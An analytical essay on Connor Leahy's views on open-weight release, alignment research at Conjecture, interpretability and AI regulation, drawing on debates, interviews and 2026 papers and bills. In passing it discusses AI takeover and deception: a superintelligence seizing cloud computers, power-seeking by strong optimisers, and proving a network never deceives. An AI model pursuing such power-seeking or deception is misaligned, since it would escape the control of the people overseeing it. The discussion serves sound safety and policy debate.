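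### Trazzi's estimate

Trazzi then tried to quantify EleutherAI's effect on a scale where the harm done by the GPT-3 paper was −1. For each of eight effects, he gave a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect | 80% range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Possible harm from later open models | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
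| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Interesting machine learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in present-day AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Creating a place where both groups talk | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |

He added up the low ends of the eight ranges, then the high ends, and got a total range of −1 to 3.275, which he read as "plausibly net good". He said that probability doesn't work like this. If each effect has a 10% chance of falling below its range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight do is one in a hundred million. Some errors will normally cancel others, so the range for the total should be narrower than his.

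With independent errors that roughly follow a bell curve, one squares half the width of each range, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The midpoints add up to 1.14, so the 80% range for the total is 1.14 ± 0.84, or about 0.3 to 2.0. Under the same assumptions, Trazzi's wider range would be about 99.9% likely to contain the answer.

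The whole range is now positive, which looks better for EleutherAI, but the errors are probably not independent. Someone who overrates the value of getting people interested in alignment will overrate all four positive entries. If all eight errors were perfectly correlated, adding the ends would be correct, and the range would again reach down to −1.

The positive entries also overlap. The core members who went into alignment are among the machine learning researchers who became interested in it, and having a place to talk was presumably part of what drew them in. Dropping the entries for the core members and the place to talk as double counting is harsh, but it moves the midpoint of the total from 1.14 to −0.06. Whether the midpoint is positive or negative therefore depends on how one divides up a single benefit, and more careful arithmetic can't fix that.

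The table is more useful for testing Leahy's 99% figure. Trazzi, though a sympathetic interviewer, put the harm from the Pile alone at 10% to 40% of the harm from the GPT-3 paper, because leading companies trained their own models on it. Leahy's figure leaves about 1% of the harm for everything that came after the paper. Both numbers are guesses, but they are far apart. The atomic bomb comparison also fits the Pile less well than it fits the other releases, because the Pile gave well-funded laboratories something they could use directly.

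### George Hotz and the chicken farm

By August 2023, when he debated George Hotz on MLST, Leahy was arguing against open release. Hotz, who had become famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, supported it. He didn't believe in truly aligned AI, and according to MLST's notes he wanted to spread AI widely so that no single system could dominate.

Hotz said he was afraid that one person or a small group would have a superintelligence and he wouldn't. Living among superintelligences didn't frighten him. He argued that a farmer rules his chickens because he is cleverer than they are, and that if governments let only trusted companies have powerful AI, everyone else would be in the chickens' position. He thought the best protection against a world full of manipulation and spam would be an AI of his own, running on his own computer and on his side.

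Leahy accepted much of this. He agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than one that killed everyone. But he didn't expect anyone to ever own a helpful one. Unless somebody solves alignment first, he said, the result is many superintelligences that fight or bargain with each other and ignore people.

Leahy challenged Hotz to take LLaMA, Meta's downloadable model, and make a version that nobody could trick into misbehaving. Hotz said he couldn't, but that this was a different problem, because a loyal friend can still be fooled. Leahy thought this was a good distinction, then asked why other people's AIs wouldn't target Hotz's. Hotz agreed that a weaker intelligence can't hold out against a stronger one. His protection therefore depended more on the balance between many AIs than on the loyalty of his own.

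Hotz thought the balance among AIs would hold because they would be inconsistent and pull in different directions. If some wanted to destroy humanity, others would oppose them. Leahy answered that AIs could have a thousand different aims that all leave no room for people. As an example of instrumental convergence, he gave a chess program whose only goal is to win but which still values a queen above a pawn. Hotz came to agree that power-seeking was inevitable in a strong optimiser, but said other AIs would get in its way. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than people could take over all of Microsoft's cloud computers today, but not if an equally good AI had checked their security first.

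Leahy imagined that he and Hotz had discovered a far better algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would post it online straight away, because otherwise government agents would come and take it. He doubted that any single discovery would give its owner more than a tenfold advantage. Leahy asked whether some of the people who downloaded it would be murderous. Hotz said yes, and pointed out that terrorists use the messaging app Signal, which both men thought was good for the world.

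That left the question of whether attack or defence has the advantage. If each owner of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to destroy the world with it, and any attempt succeeds, the chance of disaster is about 0.01% with a hundred owners and over 99.99% with ten million. To make ten million owners no more dangerous than the original hundred, defenders would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000. That may be possible with spam, where a few failures hardly matter, but it is much less plausible with a weapon that only has to work once.

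Leahy illustrated that case to Hotz with a hypothetical device that anyone could build from kitchen tools and that would destroy the universe. Hotz said that in such a world everyone is dead whatever they do. Leahy replied that people might agree not to build it. Hotz thought this could work only in small groups, and that doing it worldwide would take so much tyranny that he would rather die.

Leahy made the stronger case in this exchange, because Hotz never explained why defenders would win and at the end fell back on treating his AI as a friend and hoping for the best. But Hotz was consistent, as Leahy said with some admiration. Hotz thought a single power keeping everyone artificially content would be worse than a war that killed everybody. Someone who shares that preference can accept all of Leahy's calculation and still choose open release, because the calculation includes the risk of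 extinction but not the risk of permanent tyranny.

### Open weights since then

Leahy returned to open models in late 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He thought one of the big companies would most likely reach AGI first, by scaling, but said he wouldn't be surprised if open-source developers did. He argued that large laboratories have too much at stake to try strange ideas, whereas thousands of scattered programmers will try anything. He thought a dedicated and very lucky group of hackers could already build AGI with Meta's Llama 3 and a few good graphics cards. He declined to say which open project had surprised him. His host, Gus Docker, doubted that open models would remain close to the best models, because he didn't expect Meta's investors to keep paying for ever larger training runs.

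Open models have since caught up in a way neither of them stressed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on benchmarks. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models from early in the year, which would put it only a few months behind. He warned that open development makes AI "ungovernable", although he said he might be comfortable with open weights at this level of risk.

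Leahy's defence of EleutherAI doesn't cover a release like Kimi K3. GPT-J was far behind models that several companies already had, so publishing it gave little to anyone capable of training their own. Kimi K3 is close to the best models, and very few organisations could have built it. The research argument still applies, and a better model is more useful to study. But Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science needs models that are open in more than their weights. EleutherAI came closer to that standard by publishing the Pile alongside its models.

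The politics have shifted as well. On 24 July 2026, according to AI News (2026), two dozen companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Mozilla, urged American policymakers to protect open weights. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. That argument matches the electricity side of Leahy's comparison, and it holds as long as a model's worst uses are tolerable. Developers of ordinary software can fix a dangerous flaw by publishing an update that most users will want. But people who download a model to misuse it have no reason to accept a safer version, and they can train away its refusals.

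CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises that concern, and also reports that researchers credit open weights with helping China close the gap with the United States. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, says that Washington treats AI as a security asset to control, while Beijing uses open models to spread Chinese technology abroad. As long as that lasts, an American ban would keep only American weights off the internet. For the restrictions Leahy wants to work, rival governments would therefore have to agree on them, and Hotz told him that this kind of coordination could come only through tyranny.

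## What did he think should be done?

Leahy at first expected the solution to come from research, and was not asking governments for anything. In mid-2022, when Conjecture was new and planning for AGI within five years, he told Trazzi how he meant to organise that research.

### The plan for Conjecture

"If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said. Since nobody knew which approach to alignment would work, he wanted to turn investors' money into small teams that tried very different things. Suppose each of ten projects has a 5% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

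1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If all ten rest on the same assumption, they all fail if it is wrong, so the chance that any succeeds stays near 5%. Leahy thought Redwood Research and Anthropic were following similar directions. Conjecture would take a different one, working in London with European staff who couldn't move to the United States. A LessWrong reader liked the interview but doubted that the existing directions were so similar, since the Californian groups already seemed to be working on fairly different projects.

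One of the bets was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network. Leahy said the popular idea that networks are unreadable black boxes was "completely wrong". He said they were full of structure, some of it hard for a person to follow, and that people who studied it closely would learn a lot.

He hoped this would lead to constraints that make a network's behaviour provable. He compared such a network to a field planted with a single crop. A farmer who grows only wheat gives up variety but can forecast the harvest far more easily than one with forty plants competing for the same soil. Similarly, researchers might force a network to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its next output and not later consequences. They might then prove that a myopic network that had never encountered certain things in training would never deceive anyone. Leahy offered this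 as the general shape of a solution and did not claim to have the proof. A network that can't plan is also less useful, so a competitor who leaves out the constraint will sell a better product.

### Secrecy and profit

Conjecture kept its results private unless it had decided they were safe to publish. Leahy was worried about infohazards, true ideas that do harm when they spread. He thought a team trying to make a network more interpretable could accidentally find a trick that made it five times more efficient. He compared the policy to wearing a seat belt, and expected to publish most of the interpretability work in the end. He also wanted staff to be able to ask for secrecy without damaging their careers. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to hold back the Chinchilla paper but met a lot of resistance from colleagues.

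But Leahy also said alignment work almost always makes a model stronger, because a model that does what you want is a better model. If so, a company that withholds whatever strengthens models will withhold much of its best alignment work. Other researchers will have to rediscover that work or go without it, and outsiders won't be able to check it.

Leahy later argued on LessWrong that more information isn't automatically better. One commenter replied that an inventor of the printing press might have foreseen the witch burnings and kept the machine secret, but could not have foreseen democracy in France. That is a good warning about forecasts, but someone who can't foresee the benefits of publishing can't foresee all the harms either, and nobody can take back a published idea.

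His practical reasons for making Conjecture a for-profit company were that revenue would keep it going and that companies find it easier to hire. He thought existing models had made a huge number of dull but profitable products possible, so Conjecture could earn money without advancing the state of the art. He noted that the FTX Future Fund, then a large donor to AI safety, advised non-profits to consider becoming companies. The fund closed a few months later, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, which gives some support to his point about depending on donors.

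But investors expect returns, and the easiest way to improve a dull product is to put a stronger model in it. The plan depended on Conjecture refusing to do this whenever it was dangerous, even though it needed the money. Conjecture was already short of funds when Leahy spoke to Trazzi. He said that about a third of the applicants from a single job advertisement on LessWrong were really good, and that he had found people he wanted to hire but couldn't pay them.

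### Cognitive emulation

By April 2023 he had a narrower proposal, cognitive emulation, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It means building AI that reasons in steps a person can follow and stays within roughly human limits. An accounting system of this kind might use a language model to read each invoice, then pass the figures to ordinary code that an auditor can inspect. If the total is wrong, somebody can find the step that caused the error.

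In replies collected on LessWrong in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, he described this as a way of staying below AGI, not of "doing AGI right". Doing it right, he wrote, would take far deeper mathematics and much better methods for proving that programs behave as intended. He added that the plan would look very different with an unlimited budget and 200 years.

Jeremy Gillen, who commented on the proposal, thought it might be easy to make progress on small, readable systems without learning anything about the systems that matter, those that must modify themselves to solve very hard problems. He also asked who would enforce the boundary, since the line between readable and unreadable AI is blurred and companies have a huge incentive to cross it for more capability. A research company would find that objection hard to answer, because if the safe design is also the weaker one, only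 governments can stop everyone else from building the stronger one.

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. Neither the provable constraints nor cognitive emulation has become the way that leading companies build AI.

### The black box after four years

His claim about structure has held up better. For years the main evidence against it was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition program fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons to keep them separate, so nobody could interpret a network without first separating those concepts.

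In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that neurons usually start with one idea and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain another 2 to 4%. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

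*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that neurons can be described briefly and that researchers can predict when they will fire. To test how many neurons are needed at once, the team kept the most active ones on each token and switched off the rest. In one model, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

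inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on added error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So a bigger model may be tidier and still take longer to read.

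Others doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Leahy was right that the structure is there, but he also needed it to support proofs, and a high success rate on single neurons isn't enough for that. Suppose an explanation of one answer involves twenty neurons, and each description has a 97% chance of being correct. The chance that all twenty are correct is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A proof that a model never deceives would have to cover every possible input. Leahy now emphasises how little anyone understands. In a 2026 Modern CTO interview, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he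 cited an estimate of 3% that he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Dying with dignity

Leahy's attitude to failure also shaped what he was willing to propose. In an April 2022 post known as "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had argued that humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment in time. He suggested that people try to improve the world's odds instead of trying to save it, and count each improvement as "dignity".

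The scoring uses the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, so both add about the same dignity. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still has a reason to try to improve the odds.

Leahy told Trazzi that the post was also meant for people who reason that if everyone is about to die, any act that might prevent it is justified. They consider ideas like blowing up the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He thought that anyone who reaches this conclusion has shown that they can't be trusted to weigh up extreme acts, because they feel that something must be done, settle on this, and ignore what would happen next. He thought such people would do more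 good by aiming for partial credit than by trying to win at any cost. He compared this to reward shaping, in which programmers give a learning system points for useful steps along the way because it would take too long to reach the final goal by chance.

This is sensible advice, but the restraint doesn't come from the scoring. A reckless person could easily believe that attacking TSMC would double the odds of survival, and would give himself a lot of dignity for it. A separate rule, which one LessWrong reader drew from the post, is what stops him: if an act is far outside normal behaviour and looks terrible to most people, it probably is terrible. That rule works just as well for people who are trying to win.

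Leahy called such insights antimemes. A meme is an idea that spreads easily, and an antimeme is one that people have trouble taking in. Most are boring, so people forget them. Others hurt the listener's pride. A patient won't accept a psychologist's blunt account of what is wrong with him, so she may use a story instead. Leahy thought much of Yudkowsky's value came from noticing antimemes, and that this explained why his arguments with other researchers so often went badly.

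Readers on LessWrong found this exasperating. One complained that Leahy kept talking about antimemes without naming any, and that "there are antimemes but I can't convey them to you" is unfalsifiable. If a listener agrees, the idea has been conveyed, and if he disagrees, that counts as evidence that it is hard to convey. Another reader suggested a possible antimeme, that most people are bad at reasoning purely from consequences. But this is an ordinary claim that people can discuss without a special theory of why it is hard to hear. The complaint is fair, because calling an idea an antimeme doesn't help anyone tell whether people keep rejecting it for that reason or because it is wrong.

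### A limit on computing power

When he debated Hotz on MLST in August 2023, Leahy wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. He called this plain conservatism, arguing that if all of humanity might be at stake, people should at least take a few years to understand what they are dealing with. Hotz, by contrast, didn't want any single organisation to hold more than half of the world's computing power.

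AI improves because developers use more computing power and because better software gets more out of it. In his LessWrong comments, Leahy called this a double exponential and thought a cap on computing power would reduce it to a single one. To use made-up numbers, if computing power grew fourfold each year and software doubled its efficiency, the combined improvement would be eightfold a year, or about 33,000-fold in five years. With computing power frozen, the five-year improvement would be 32-fold. To stop progress completely in this example, governments would have to halve the cap every year.

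Leahy claimed only that the cap would buy time. He told Hotz that over a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they found the right software, and that stopping immediately would not remove the danger. One commenter thought it was late even for the cap, and listed the billions that Amazon, Google and others were putting into data centres. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on LessWrong, argued that if campaigners justify a pause by the risk of deceptive AI, the pause will end when somebody produces a fix that looks good enough to politicians, even if people still can't be trusted with what comes next. Leahy thought this position was reasonable, and said better global coordination would help but that there was little time to achieve it.

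He also suggested an international research centre, a global moratorium, and criminal liability for developers whose models cause damage. Liability had interested him since at least 2021, when he described on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* how a Google Maps routing change had sent heavy traffic through a quiet neighbourhood in Los Angeles. Nobody at Google had intended this, and he asked whether anyone should be liable.

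### Jezos, institutions and China

Any limit depends on the people who enforce it, and by 2024 Leahy was discussing this too. MLST recorded interviews with him on the day of his debate with Jezos of e/acc. The notes list chapters on populism, governance and agency, and topics including how agency relates to power, whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, and the need for "dynamic, competent, and incorruptible institutions". They also mention Hume's guillotine, the principle that we can't derive what we ought to do from facts alone. This is a natural objection to e/acc, whose supporters like to appeal to thermodynamics. Even if the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, people may want something else. The hosts added that they considered both men's views quite extreme.

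Institutions like that would answer much of what Hotz feared, but few governments have any, and Leahy's proposals can't wait for them.

His proposals also have to cover China. A critic on LessWrong challenged Leahy over an old podcast remark about China and the race to AGI. Leahy replied that American companies alone had been driving the race when he made the recording. Two years later, he said, those companies had the race they had asked for, and others had joined it. He added that the critic had picked one line from one podcast, and said, "I think out-loud a lot, and I update a lot". The critic apologised for the tone, then asked whether Leahy admitted he had been wrong and what he would now do differently.

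We can reasonably excuse a few remarks that don't hold up from someone who talks for hours in public. But Leahy should have answered the critic's second question, because the case for a domestic ban is very different when a foreign rival is close behind.

In later interviews, Leahy proposes an agreement between America and China. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarises his view that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is "an adversary" rather than a weapon. He thinks any country that builds it will be destroyed, so it doesn't matter who gets there first. Under the agreement he wants, America and China could each check that the other isn't building it.

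Even if he is right about the danger, the checks are necessary because each country's decision to build a superintelligence depends on what it expects the other to do, and inspections can change that expectation. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 10 and one that escapes at −100. If its rival stays out, the government needs to be over 90% sure of control before building is worth the risk. If it expects the rival to build a fatal one anyway, staying out is also worth −100, so even a 1% chance of control makes building look better.

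### What he asks for now

Leahy now works in Washington. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as the group's US Executive Director. ControlAI campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence and has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because they wouldn't address the risk of extinction.

His priorities have changed a good deal since 2022. According to a machine-written profile beside his 2021 conversation with Rutt on the site CEOInterviews, he said in April 2026 that most technical safety work makes sense after a ban. In the same account, he called hardware controls a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Three years earlier, he had considered a limit on computing power the obvious first step.

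On Modern CTO, Leahy said he wants a law making it a crime to try to build superintelligence, just as it is a crime to try to build a nuclear bomb, even if the attempt fails. Governments would regulate the steps toward superintelligence, above all the use of AI to develop better AI without human input. Everything else, such as AI for medicine, could continue.

The host, Joel Beasley, asked where the line was. Leahy said nobody knows, and that this is the reason to stop. He compared the situation to driving through thick fog towards a cliff. ControlAI borrows a broad definition from a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Leahy paraphrased as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. The uncertainty is a good argument for caution, but under a criminal law, engineers need to know whether their next training run is legal. They would have to rely mostly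 on the rules on earlier steps to know that.

Beasley thought Congress would act only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11. Leahy disagreed, saying there had already been many warnings and that 99% of the work behind a law happens before the event that gets the credit for it. Most people he meets in Congress have never heard of superintelligence, and he estimates that over 80% leave a half-hour meeting alarmed. Their alarm may not lead to votes, but if his estimate is even roughly right, the danger of AI is not an antimeme, since most people grasp it as soon as someone explains it.

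In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill closest to his demand. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

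Three less drastic bills were before Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would not satisfy Leahy, because he thinks a superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists.

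The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, comes closest to Leahy's position. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, much as he suggested in 2023. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, the step Leahy most wants governments to control. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill this month, those measures would begin in mid-2028, a year after the five-year horizon Leahy set for Conjecture ends.
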